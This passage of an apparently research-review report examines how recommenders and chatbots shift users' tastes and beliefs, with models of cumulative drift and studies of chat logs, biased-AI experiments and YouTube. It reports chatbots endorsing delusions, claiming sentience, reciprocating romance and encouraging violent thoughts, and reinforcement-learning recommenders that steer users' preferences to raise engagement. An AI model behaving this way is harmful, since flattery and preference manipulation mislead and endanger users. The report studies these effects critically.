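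In the paper's example, she skips all mainstream items and consumes every niche item, including those she dislikes. The system's rule as printed doesn't require her to consume the niche items she dislikes, because it already classifies anyone who picks nothing as a minority user. With the paper's payoffs, honesty is worth 2.05 to her, skipping mainstream items 2.10, and doing both 2.07. The small advantage of skipping depends on the very short trial. If the trial were ten times as long, an honest user's risk would be below 5% and skipping would not benefit her. The general theorem, that some users misrepresent their tastes if they care enough about the future, doesn't rely on this example.

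This kind of resistance redirects the loop by moving the system's picture of the user away from her real taste and towards a stereotype of her group. If her taste also followed exposure, as under mere exposure, the purely niche feed she obtained would then weaken her liking for the mainstream. Users can also steer in a direction they prefer, as the respondent who liked animal videos did. A strategic user changes the information she gives the system, whereas a user who knows about a chatbot's sycophancy discounts what it says.

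Strategic behaviour also undermines the reaction rule in most models of the loop, which assumes that a click depends only on the user's state and the item. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) prove that strategic behaviour can help a platform as long as the algorithm stays the same and the platform's interests are close enough to the user's. But the data are then misleading about how the user would behave under another algorithm. Inferring drift from clicks has the same problem. People in the music experiment pressed more buttons because of what they had heard about the algorithm, and under a model that assumes honest users, this could look like a change in taste.

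### Users who leave

Some users simply come back less often. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, keep tastes fixed and let the visiting rate a, between 0 and 1, change at a speed proportional to

a·(2q − 1),

where q is the probability that the system correctly identifies whether the user prefers popular or niche content. If q stays above one half, she ends up visiting at the highest possible rate. If it stays below, her visits die out.

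Other users affect this single-user loop through q. The recommender learns one rule from everybody's visits, so the group that visits more has more influence on it. When the share of popular-content users exceeds a threshold, the system serves niche users badly, so they visit less and it learns even less about them. In one simulation, niche users left when the two groups were equally large, but both groups stayed when popular-content users made up a quarter of all users.

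The threshold moves as visiting rates change, so an early trend can reverse. In another example with two equal groups, the threshold started at about 0.53, and both groups visited more often at first. By the time visiting rates had risen from 0.50 to about 0.60 for popular-content users and 0.51 for niche users, the threshold had fallen to 0.49, and niche users then visited less and less often.

Shashidhar and colleagues also analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Nearly half of the users who mostly played niche items stopped using the platform for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. This difference fits the model but doesn't establish that poor recommendations caused the niche listeners to stop.

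Because tastes are fixed here, the model can't show how fewer visits affect drift. Under mere exposure alone, fewer visits would only delay drift, since a user who visits a tenth as often takes ten times as long to reach the same fixed point. If hedonic adaptation continues between visits, fewer visits also reduce the final drift. With the strengths of 0.1 and 0.01 from the earlier simulations, visiting a tenth as often reduces it from 91% of the distance to the item to 50%.

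Departures can also be mistaken for drift in users' tastes. When niche users leave, the average taste on the platform narrows although nobody's taste has changed. In a model with a constant set of users, this narrowing would look like the recommender's influence on them.

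## How is cumulative drift measured, and how do small shifts add up?

The size of a user's drift depends on which baseline the researcher chooses. In the vaccine conversations simulated by Chandra and colleagues, a user who starts at even odds may become certain that vaccines are dangerous, a move of 50 percentage points from her starting belief. But an impartial chatbot would almost certainly have led her to the truth eventually, so her belief is nearly 100 points from the one she would have reached with it. A user who becomes certain that vaccines are safe has also moved 50 points from her starting belief, but she ends up almost exactly where an impartial chatbot would have led her.

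### Start, random recommender or no system

The user's initial state is the easiest baseline, because using it requires no estimate of what would have happened without the system. But drift measured this way counts changes that would have happened anyway as the system's effect, and misses changes that the system prevented. Suppose a user's interest in sports is temporarily at 1 and would return to its usual level of 0, as under the hedonic adaptation rule of Curmei and colleagues. If a recommender shows her enough sports to keep her interest at 1, the drift is 0 when measured from her initial state, but 1 when measured from where her interest would have settled without the system.

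Rossi and colleagues measure opinion distortion against a random recommender. This isolates the effect of personalisation, because both recommenders send the same number of articles and differ only in how they choose them. However, a random recommender also influences users, both in their example and in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. A platform whose whole catalogue changes users' opinions could therefore show little distortion on this measure.

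The third baseline is what would happen to the user without the system. Carroll and colleagues use it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, but only to test whether a system influences a user, not how much.

It is also unclear what a user would do without the system, since she would still search and browse. *To Recommend or Not?* (2021) compares recommended items with an "organic" process in which users choose for themselves. Both processes have the same noise and the same logic of choice, but they differ in who controls the matching and what information is used. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), which credits the organic model to Chang and Ugander, describes it as a simulation of consumption without a recommender. The model leaves out how users react to recommendations, so it gives a baseline for what a user consumes but not for how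 her taste develops. To get a baseline for taste, a researcher would have to feed the self-chosen items into a rule for how taste changes, such as mere exposure.

### Estimating drift before a system is deployed

Nobody can observe the same user both with and without a system, so *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using records of past use to estimate how the user's preferences would change in each case.

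In this model, each user has a hidden internal state that contains her preferences u and anything else that determines how she will change, such as her expectations about future content. At each step the system shows her a list of items, she picks one, x, and her internal state changes in response to the list. The item's value to her is uᵀx, as in the earlier vector models. An observer sees only the lists and the choices.

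The method assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices:

P(x) ∝ (share of x in the list)·e^(β·uᵀx),

where β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. The rule for how her preferences change, which most earlier models assume, is left for a neural network to learn.

The network receives a user's past lists and choices and produces a probability distribution over her next preferences. The choice rule turns this distribution into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. The training data contain no direct record of preferences, so the network's output can be interpreted as preferences only because the choice rule links it to choices.

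To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researcher lets it produce a list, draws the user's choice from the network's prediction, adds the list and the choice to the user's history, and repeats. The average over many runs is the predicted path. Existing users may already have changed under the old recommender, so a second version of the method first estimates their initial preferences from their later choices, then replays their history under a different recommender.

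### Natural preference shifts and the distance formula

Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted path of a user's preferences with two baselines. One keeps her initial preferences constant. The other is her *natural preference shift*, which ideally means how her preferences would develop if she could see and process all content herself. Since no user can do this, they approximate it with a random recommender.

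The distance from a baseline is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜ^safe ],

where xₜ is the item she picked, uₜ her actual preferences and uₜ^safe her preferences under the baseline. D is large if she now values items that she would not have valued under the baseline. In the earlier two-item example, the later content was worth 1.5 to the changed user and 0.5 by her original taste, so D is 1.

D can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose tastes and items are directions on a circle, and a user's taste moves from 130° to 90° while she still picks an item at 130°. The item's value to her falls from 1 to cos 40° = 0.77, so this step adds −0.23 to D even though her taste has moved by 40°.

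D also keeps growing after the user stops changing. If her taste moves from 130° to 270° and stays there, every item at 270° adds another 1.77. Dean and Morgenstern's measure of lost stability, the sum of 1 − p(t)ᵀp(0) over time, has the same property. They prove that repeating any single item other than a perfect match makes this sum grow in proportion to time, even though the user's taste settles. Such sums depend on both how far a user is from the baseline and how long she has been away from it, so it makes sense to compare them only over equal periods.

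### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes started near 130°. These users tend to adopt tastes that match the content they expect to see. They choose least randomly when their tastes are near 270°, so a recommender gets the most engagement from users there. Carroll and colleagues chose this setting so that a long-horizon system would gain from changing users' tastes.

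Under random recommendations, tastes drifted mostly towards 80°. A myopic recommender drew them the other way, towards 270°, and one trained by reinforcement learning did so much more strongly. Penalised versions of both recommenders were trained to maximise engagement minus a multiple of both distances. With the paper's weights, this objective amounts to the sum of the chosen items' value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

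| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

By the sum, the reinforcement-learning recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised reinforcement-learning one. The sum includes engagement, so these percentages are not differences in drift. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the distance from initial preferences. This is 7.57 for the reinforcement-learning recommender and 3.72 for the myopic one, so the former causes about twice as much drift.

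For the penalised reinforcement-learning recommender, the same subtraction gives −0.93. Its users' tastes changed too, but it kept serving their original tastes. Its engagement was about 30% lower than that of unpenalised reinforcement learning, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slightly lower. The penalised recommender's high total is unsurprising, since it was trained to maximise that total.

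### How accurate are the estimates?

The figures in the table rely on full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues used the trained network instead, it ranked the penalised and unpenalised reinforcement-learning recommenders correctly but underestimated the drift from the unpenalised one. Its estimates imply a distance of 4.30 from initial preferences instead of 7.57, and 3.53 from natural preferences instead of 8.58. The network probably underestimated drift because its training records came from recommenders that chose largely at random and rarely pushed users that far. The method may therefore be least accurate for the systems that cause the most drift.

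Carroll and colleagues also tested the effect of assuming the wrong choice rule by giving the network incorrect values of β. The network still predicted users' next preferences about as well as an exact calculation with full knowledge of the users. The wrong rule predicted choices less accurately, so a designer could compare candidate rules on that accuracy.

This test covers only moderate errors in one parameter, and larger errors made the results worse. Strategic users, who click to steer their feeds, break the rule in a different way. Some errors would also be impossible to detect from the choices, because the rule depends only on the product of β and u. A user whose preferences have become twice as strong makes choices exactly like one who has become twice as consistent. The simulation avoids this ambiguity by giving all preferences the same strength.

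All the users in these experiments are synthetic, and Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to change in more complex ways, for example through beliefs about the world. The baselines may also be undesirable. A random recommender reflects its catalogue, so if most of the catalogue is sensational, the "natural" shift in preferences is towards sensational content. The formula can then penalise a system that steers users away from it. The initial-preferences baseline penalises any learning, and Carroll and colleagues say they would not want a system that tries to keep preferences static.

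### Adding up small shifts

Suppose that each step moves the user by d relative to the baseline, and that a share ρ of her existing drift, called the *retention*, survives to the next step. After T steps her total drift is

d·(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(T−1)) = d·(1 − ρ^T)/(1 − ρ).

This is the linear map from the start of the report with a = ρ and b = d. If ρ is below 1, drift approaches the limit d/(1 − ρ). In Rossi and colleagues' example, ρ is the memory weight, 0.70, and d is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, so the limit is 0.45, the distortion derived earlier.

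With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99, drift approaches a limit of 1 and gets halfway there after about 69 steps. Small differences in retention change the limit substantially, from 0.5 at ρ = 0.98 to 10 at ρ = 0.999. With ρ = 1, nothing fades and drift grows without limit, reaching 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 1,000.

In a closed loop, ρ includes the loop gain, so a gain of 0.01 can raise ρ from 0.98 to 0.99 and double the limit. If ρ exceeds 1, each step amplifies the existing drift, which then grows exponentially.

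Drift also adds up differently if the steps vary in direction or size. If nothing fades but each step goes in a random direction, most steps cancel out, and the typical distance is d·√T. If the steps all go the same way but shrink as d/t, the total is about d·(ln T + 0.58), which grows slowly but without limit. The table compares these cases for d = 0.01.

| Steps | Fading (ρ = 0.99) | Constant (ρ = 1) | Random directions | Shrinking (d/t) | Reinforcing (ρ = 1.01) |
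|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.07 | about 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 100 | 1 | 0.10 | about 10⁴³ |

Steps shrink over time when a user averages over her whole past. In Agarwal and Brown's model, the latest choice moves her memory by a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the remaining distance. Because the step depends on the distance left, her memory still approaches a limit, but more slowly than with a constant fraction. In their later model with forgetting, a memory of constant length corresponds to a constant ρ.

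Dean and Morgenstern's rule behaves similarly. If the step size starts at 0.1 and shrinks as 1/(t + 10), a user who starts 60° from an item is still 19° away after 40 showings, compared with 2° if the step size stays at 0.1.

### How drift grows in each model

The next table sorts the earlier models by how drift grows while the system keeps pushing in the same way.

| Growth | Model | What caps the drift |
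|---|---|---|
| Levels off | Rossi and colleagues | The user's prejudice and the range of article positions |
| Levels off | Curmei and colleagues, mere exposure | The content shown |
| Levels off | Curmei and colleagues, hedonic adaptation | The user's usual taste |
| Levels off | Liu and colleagues | Satiation fades between showings |
| Levels off | Davidson and Ye; Chee and colleagues | Averaging with a constant starting opinion or profile |
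| Levels off slowly | Agarwal and Brown (2022) | A history made up of one item |
| Linear | Jiang and colleagues, items with positive δ | Nothing, though click probability stops at 0% or 100% |
| Linear in log odds | Chandra and colleagues, naive user already near certainty | Nothing, though probability stops at 100% |
| Square root, in log odds | Chandra and colleagues, control bot that always hallucinates | Nothing, though probability stops at 100% |
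| Logarithmic or slower | Kalimeris and colleagues, finite catalogue | Nothing, but each step becomes tiny |
| Exponential at first | Dean and Morgenstern, constant step size | The item or its exact opposite |
| Exponential at first | *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, above the threshold | The user's doubt |
| Exponential at first | Kasirzadeh and Evans | A click probability of 0.75 |
| Exponential | Qiu and colleagues, the group's confidence | Nothing, as long as mutual trust stays above the threshold |

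Some models don't fit into the table. Under operant conditioning, preferences swing back and forth, so the shifts don't accumulate. In the models of strategic users and of users who leave the system, tastes are fixed.

The class depends on the measurement scale as well as the model. With the control bot, the typical distance after 100 replies is 0.405 × √100, or about 4 in log odds. For a user who started at even odds, this is about 98% confidence in one answer or the other, so further growth in log odds hardly changes her probability.

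### Why short studies cannot tell these patterns apart

After ten steps, fading drift has reached 0.096, constant drift 0.100 and reinforcing drift 0.105. As long as the individual shifts have shrunk only slightly, total fading drift is smaller than total constant drift by a fraction of about (T − 1)(1 − ρ)/2, which is 4.5% here.

Suppose that d is 0.01 standard deviations of the outcome, and that a study compares people who use the system with a baseline group. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the study needs about 1,600 people per group to detect the total effect of 0.1 after ten steps. To distinguish 0.096 from 0.100, it would need about 800,000 per group, even if the researchers already knew d. After 100 steps the two totals are 0.63 and 1, and about 120 people per group would be enough to tell them apart. In practice d is unknown, so a study would also have to measure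 drift at several times to see whether it slows.

When the steps are random, some users move one way and others the opposite way, so the group average doesn't change. A study that compares averages would find no effect, because the drift would show only as a growing spread between users.

The psychological experiments that Curmei and colleagues review are also too short to show where growth stops. For product proportions, the average gain was 0.2 points per exposure on a 7-point scale. At that rate, someone who started at the bottom would reach the top after 30 exposures, so growth has to stop by then, but the average doesn't show where. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the proportions were, the gain was only 0.03 points, and reaching the top would take 200 exposures.

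An easier approach might be to stop the recommendations and see how much of the effect fades. With ρ = 0.99, half should be gone after 69 more steps. But a pause removes the loop gain, so it can make retention look lower than it is while the system runs. It can also make retention look higher, because under mere exposure only new content displaces an old taste. Nothing then fades during a pause, and a drift that would level off with continued use looks permanent.

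A study therefore has to run the loop for roughly 1/(1 − ρ) steps, without knowing ρ in advance. If the first step is 0.01 and the total drift after 100 steps is less than 10% below a straight line, the fading formula implies that any limit is above about 4.6. The data would still not show whether a limit exists.

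## Do the models match what has been measured?

No published study has followed one user and one adapting system through the whole loop for long enough to fit these models in full. Researchers have instead measured parts of the loop. Chat logs show how users and chatbots influence each other within a conversation, experiments show how people respond to a biased system, and studies of film ratings and YouTube test whether recommendations narrow what people consume or change their opinions.

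### The chat logs of 19 people

Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages between 19 people and the chatbots they were using when they experienced delusions. Many of these people came from a support group for users who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Ten mainly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning an apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing one.

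*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that about half of the logs in this collection contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of AI sentience. In all but one log, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Once either side had expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would users talking longer because they were already attached to the chatbot.

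Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages and violent thoughts about others in 82. According to the paper's chart, the chatbot encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in a sixth. (One passage gives 17% for encouragement, probably by confusing the two figures.)

### Four pathways of influence

In Mehta and colleagues' model, the log odds that a user's next message endorses a delusion are

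α + β₁·z₁ + β₂·z₂,

where α is her personal starting level, z₁ the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ that of her own. A matching formula describes the chatbot's next message. This gives four pathways, and the influence along each one follows

z(t) = e^(−λ)·(z(t−1) + u(t)),

where u(t) counts the new delusional messages from the source and λ is the rate of decay. Each z is therefore a fading sum, with a retention of e^(−λ) per message.

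The table gives the paper's estimated strengths (β), half-lives and average accumulated influence (β·z). The two columns in between follow from the estimates. One shows how much a single delusional message multiplies the odds that the next message on that pathway is delusional, and the other is the sum of its effects on all later messages, in log odds.

| Pathway | Strength | Half-life, in messages by the influenced party | Effect on next odds | Summed effect | Average accumulated influence |
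|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| User to herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.09 |

The strength of 5.68 exaggerates the user's influence on the chatbot, because the formula applies the decay before the first reply, and only 22% of the influence is left by then. For a typical participant, one delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%. Mehta and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot. The chatbot's influence is the larger of the two by the third message, but by then it raises the odds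 of a delusional message by only about 10%.

The chatbot's influence on itself dominates because it fades slowly and because chatbots often produce delusional messages. It has the same strength as the chatbot's influence on the user, but its summed effect is more than four times as large. Users' influence on themselves lasts almost as long, but they endorse delusions only about half as often as chatbots do. Multiplying the chatbot's summed effect on itself by the share of its messages that are delusional gives 4.0 × 0.286, or about 1.1, close to the average in the table. The chatbot's influence on itself multiplied the odds of delusion by at least 7.4 in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, while users' influence on themselves did so in only 2.8% of theirs.

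The chatbot models leave out the effect of a chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations and in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, a sycophantic chatbot supports the user's new view as soon as she changes her mind. The estimates support the assumption that the user's influence on the chatbot is brief, but they also suggest that a real chatbot's earlier replies lead it to keep supporting the delusion after she has expressed doubt.

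### Is the loop two-way, and does it lock in?

Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots influence users at all by refitting the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. Twice the difference gives χ² = 2,988.49 with 3 degrees of freedom, because the smaller model lacks three parameters: the pathway's average strength, its variation between people and its decay rate. A difference this large would practically never arise by chance if the pathway did not help predict the data.

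But the statistic also grows with the number of messages, and the logs contain about 181,000 from users. On average, the full model gives the actual label of a user's message a probability about 0.8% higher, in relative terms, than the smaller model does. So the logs give strong evidence of a two-way association, even though the full model predicts individual messages only slightly better.

We can also use the published averages to check roughly for lock-in, by replacing individual messages with their average frequency. For an average participant, the model has just one steady state, with delusions in about 12% of the chatbot's messages and 6% of the user's. If the chatbot's influence on itself is one standard deviation above the average, the model has two stable states, one where the chatbot endorses delusions in about a fifth of its messages and one where it endorses them in more than nine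 tenths. Even in the worse state, an otherwise average user endorses delusions in only about one message in six, so the lock-in is mainly in the chatbot's behavior. Since the influence lasts only a few messages, chance would probably move real conversations between the two states.

This calculation applies only within a conversation. The model resets accumulated influence to zero at the start of each conversation, and the median conversation in these logs had just 14 messages. Any belief a user carries from one day to the next can appear only in her starting level α, which stays constant. The fading influence therefore doesn't refute Chandra and colleagues' assumption that beliefs don't fade, because a user may keep a belief without repeating it.

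### Other explanations for the chat-log results

The participants were people whose conversations had gone badly, so their logs can't show how often such loops occur or how strong they are for most users. The estimates also depend on the language model's labels, which Mehta and colleagues treat as free of error. When three human raters checked a sample, the majority judgement was that about a third of the user messages labelled delusional were not.

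The labelling method may create some apparent influence. The language model labelled each message using the previous three as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could make an ambiguous user message look delusional. A conversation's topic could also create apparent influence. Each participant has a single starting level for all conversations, whatever the topic, so an earlier delusional message helps predict later ones partly because it indicates the topic.

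For these reasons, the results show prediction over time, known as *Granger causality*, but not causation. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the decisive experiment, giving some people a chatbot that feeds their delusions, would be unethical.

Less dangerous experiments can test single links, such as the flattery gain in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made users trust, prefer and depend on a chatbot more. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot lower than the default one. The gain may therefore be positive or negative depending on the subject of the conversation and how obvious the flattery is.

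### People who learn from a biased AI

There is clearer causal evidence that people can adopt a system's bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "sad" for 65% of new groups.

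Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces, seeing the network's answer each time after giving their own. Beforehand, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, this rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. The average over all six blocks was 56.3%, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations. Because participants answered first, they were not simply copying the network, and the change was in their own judgement.

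Answers from other people had no such effect. Those answers were less biased than the network's, and participants trusted them less. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with a person. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network to participants as a human, the share of "sad" answers in the last block reached only 55.3%.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias toward "sad", it answered "sad" every time, because always choosing the more common answer is the best strategy when the pictures don't help predict the answer. The system overshot the users, which is the reverse of what happens in Kalimeris and colleagues' model.

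Two further experiments used other tasks. In one, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. In a follow-up with five blocks of this algorithm alone, the bias reached 5.0 points, an effect of 0.72 standard deviations. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. In this they resembled Chandra and colleagues' naive user more than their informed one.

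The last experiment used pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. After seeing them, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4% before. The change was 0.46 standard deviations larger than in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

These experiments support the models' assumption that repeated exposure moves people towards a system's output. They don't test the closed loop, because none of the systems learned from the people it had influenced. They also can't show where this movement stops. In the faces experiment, a straight line from the first block to the last would give an average of 56.1% "sad" answers, and a curve levelling off at the network's own rate of 65% would give 57.0%. The observed average of 56.3% has a standard error of 1.1 points, so it is consistent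 with both the line and the curve.

### Displayed ratings change users' own ratings

Many recommenders show a predicted rating next to an item and later ask the user to rate it. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that secretly raised or lowered this prediction. A change of one star moved the user's own rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television programmes, songs and jokes, even when people rated the item right after experiencing it. Raising a song's displayed rating by one star also increased what people were willing to pay for it by almost 20%.

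By itself, this effect seems too small to sustain errors in a loop, though it can slow their correction. Suppose a system overestimates a user's liking for a programme by one star, shows her the estimate and then adopts her rating as its new estimate. Over successive rounds, the error falls to 0.35 stars, then 0.12, then 0.04. This is the linear map with a = 0.35, and its fixed point is the correct rating. If the system instead gives 90% of the weight to its old estimate, a is 0.935, and the error takes about ten rounds to halve, compared with between six and seven if the displayed rating had no influence.

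The effect may also lie in how users report their preferences rather than in the preferences themselves. If so, a model that infers taste from ratings would wrongly treat a change in the reaction rule as a change in the user. Users' willingness to pay more suggests that they aren't only using the rating scale differently. A list of recommended items without predicted ratings produced no discernible bias, so the effect seems to come from seeing the predicted rating, not merely from being told that an item is recommended.

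### Do recommendations narrow what people consume?

Several recommender models predict that the system's selection narrows over time and the user's consumption narrows with it. Nguyen (2014) tested this on MovieLens, which recommends films based on users' ratings. The researchers divided each user's history into blocks of ten ratings and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. They compared users who had followed recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never done so.

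Both the recommendations and the films that users rated became less varied over time, as the models predict. But the films rated lost less variety among users who followed recommendations than among those who didn't. This contradicts the idea that the recommender causes the loss of variety, although comparing users only with their own starting points would have suggested that it does.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* offers an explanation based on simulations in which each user consumes increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Recommendations counteract this narrowing but make different users more alike. A likely reason is that a user who doesn't know what else she might enjoy stays close to what she knows, while a recommendation gives her a reason to try something further away. The models of Jiang and colleagues and of Kalimeris and colleagues leave out this uncertainty,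 so their recommenders have no natural narrowing to counteract.

The MovieLens comparison is observational, and people who follow recommendations may be more adventurous to begin with. The researchers also removed each user's first 15 ratings and the next three months of data, to exclude films seen before joining. The study would therefore miss any change during that period, and in Jiang and colleagues' model most of the change in clicks comes early.

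### The amplification paradox

Studies of YouTube also seem to contradict one another. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) lists one that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and others in which the recommender favoured mainstream channels over radical ones. The results depend partly on whether a study uses automated accounts or real people. Automated accounts that follow recommendations blindly tend to reach more extreme content, while records of real people suggest that they mostly find it by other routes, such as links from other websites.

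*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* shows how both findings can be true of one system. Its simulation has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. The recommender offers each user 20 items that similar users have consumed. The extreme topics are valuable to a few users and nearly worthless to the rest.

When simulated users picked at random from the recommendations, they were shown extreme content more and more often. For those who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% after 20 steps. When users chose according to their preferences, they consumed extreme items no more often than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Most users ignored extreme items, which the system then recommended less often.

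The simulation explains how the two kinds of study can disagree, but it doesn't establish that YouTube works this way. The paper presents it as an existence proof and tries only one set of parameters. It also keeps users' preferences constant, so it can't show how they drift. Ignoring extreme content protects a user's taste if only the items she chooses can change it, but not if seeing a headline is enough, as Rossi and colleagues assume.

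### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested how recommendations affect opinions. They ran four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, on a video site that looked like YouTube. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations shown after the previous video. The balanced version of the site recommended two videos on each side of the issue, and the slanted version recommended three on the same side as the last video and one on the other.

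With the slanted version, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only significant effects were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the third experiment. The first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

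In the fourth experiment, participants watched a prescribed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase made no detectable difference, although moderates' opinions depended on which side the videos took. YouTube's actual recommendations, which Liu and colleagues collected for the first three experiments, didn't become more extreme from one video to the next.

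These results count against rapid polarisation, but they don't contradict every model in which content moves opinions. People still chose what to watch, so the two versions led to only slightly different viewing. With the weights from Rossi and colleagues' example, a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over four videos would move opinions by only 0.02 to 0.05 on this scale, about the size of the smallest effects the experiments could detect. If the slant of the recommendations influenced people whether or not they watched the videos, the same weights would give an effect of almost 0.1. The experiments would have detected that, so they are evidence against recommendations having such a strong influence.

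Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, so the experiments provide little evidence about cumulative drift. An undetected shift of 0.02 per session would add up to 0.2 in the long run if 90% of it survived to the next session, and to almost nothing if it faded within a day. Liu and colleagues cite some evidence from longer periods. In a study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, nudges led people to watch more balanced news but did not detectably change their attitudes. The other null results they list include a Facebook experiment on like-minded sources.

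Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users, then switched some of them to moderate content. For accounts with an extremist history, YouTube's recommendations quickly adapted to the new behaviour. In Rossi and colleagues' model, a long click record causes lock-in. A platform that gives more weight to recent behaviour avoids this, although a user who keeps choosing the same content may still stay where she is.

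### Predictions that remain untested

None of these studies tests the prediction that a belief locks in abruptly once a chatbot's agreement passes a threshold. To test it, researchers would have to compare several levels of agreement and follow users with different starting beliefs until those beliefs settle. Conlon and Schwardmann compared only two levels, in short conversations. To test whether lock-in outlasts its cause, researchers would also have to lower the agreement again and see whether the belief reverts.

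The claim that long-horizon systems gain by changing their users also rests on simulations. Testing it would require comparing systems trained on users' immediate reactions with systems trained on their long-term reactions, and measuring users' preferences by something other than their clicks. It would be easier to test a full feedback loop in a harmless task. Researchers could retrain Glickman and Sharot's network after each block on the answers of the people it had just influenced, while a control group continued with the original network. If the loop amplifies bias, the people using the retrained network should become more biased than the control group.

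Researchers also don't know how long such shifts last, so they can't estimate retention. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the bias persists after the interaction ends, and Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has examined whether a displayed rating still has an influence days or weeks later.

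## Which changes to the system limit drift?

Some remedies have already come up. A recommender can explore more but get fewer clicks, a chatbot can stick to facts or warn its users, and a designer can use path-specific objectives or penalise induced shifts. Other proposals change the catalogue, the mix of items or the ranking of particular content, or limit the total influence a system may have. Each depends on an assumption about how users change.

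### A catalogue that keeps growing

Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often the system shows any one item. In their simulation, each showing changes the user's interest by at most 0.01, so a limit of 50 showings caps the total change at 0.5. A change of that size would raise a click probability of 62% to 73%. A recommender that shows five items per step then needs at least one new item every ten steps, so the pool must grow in proportion to time, though it can grow slowly.

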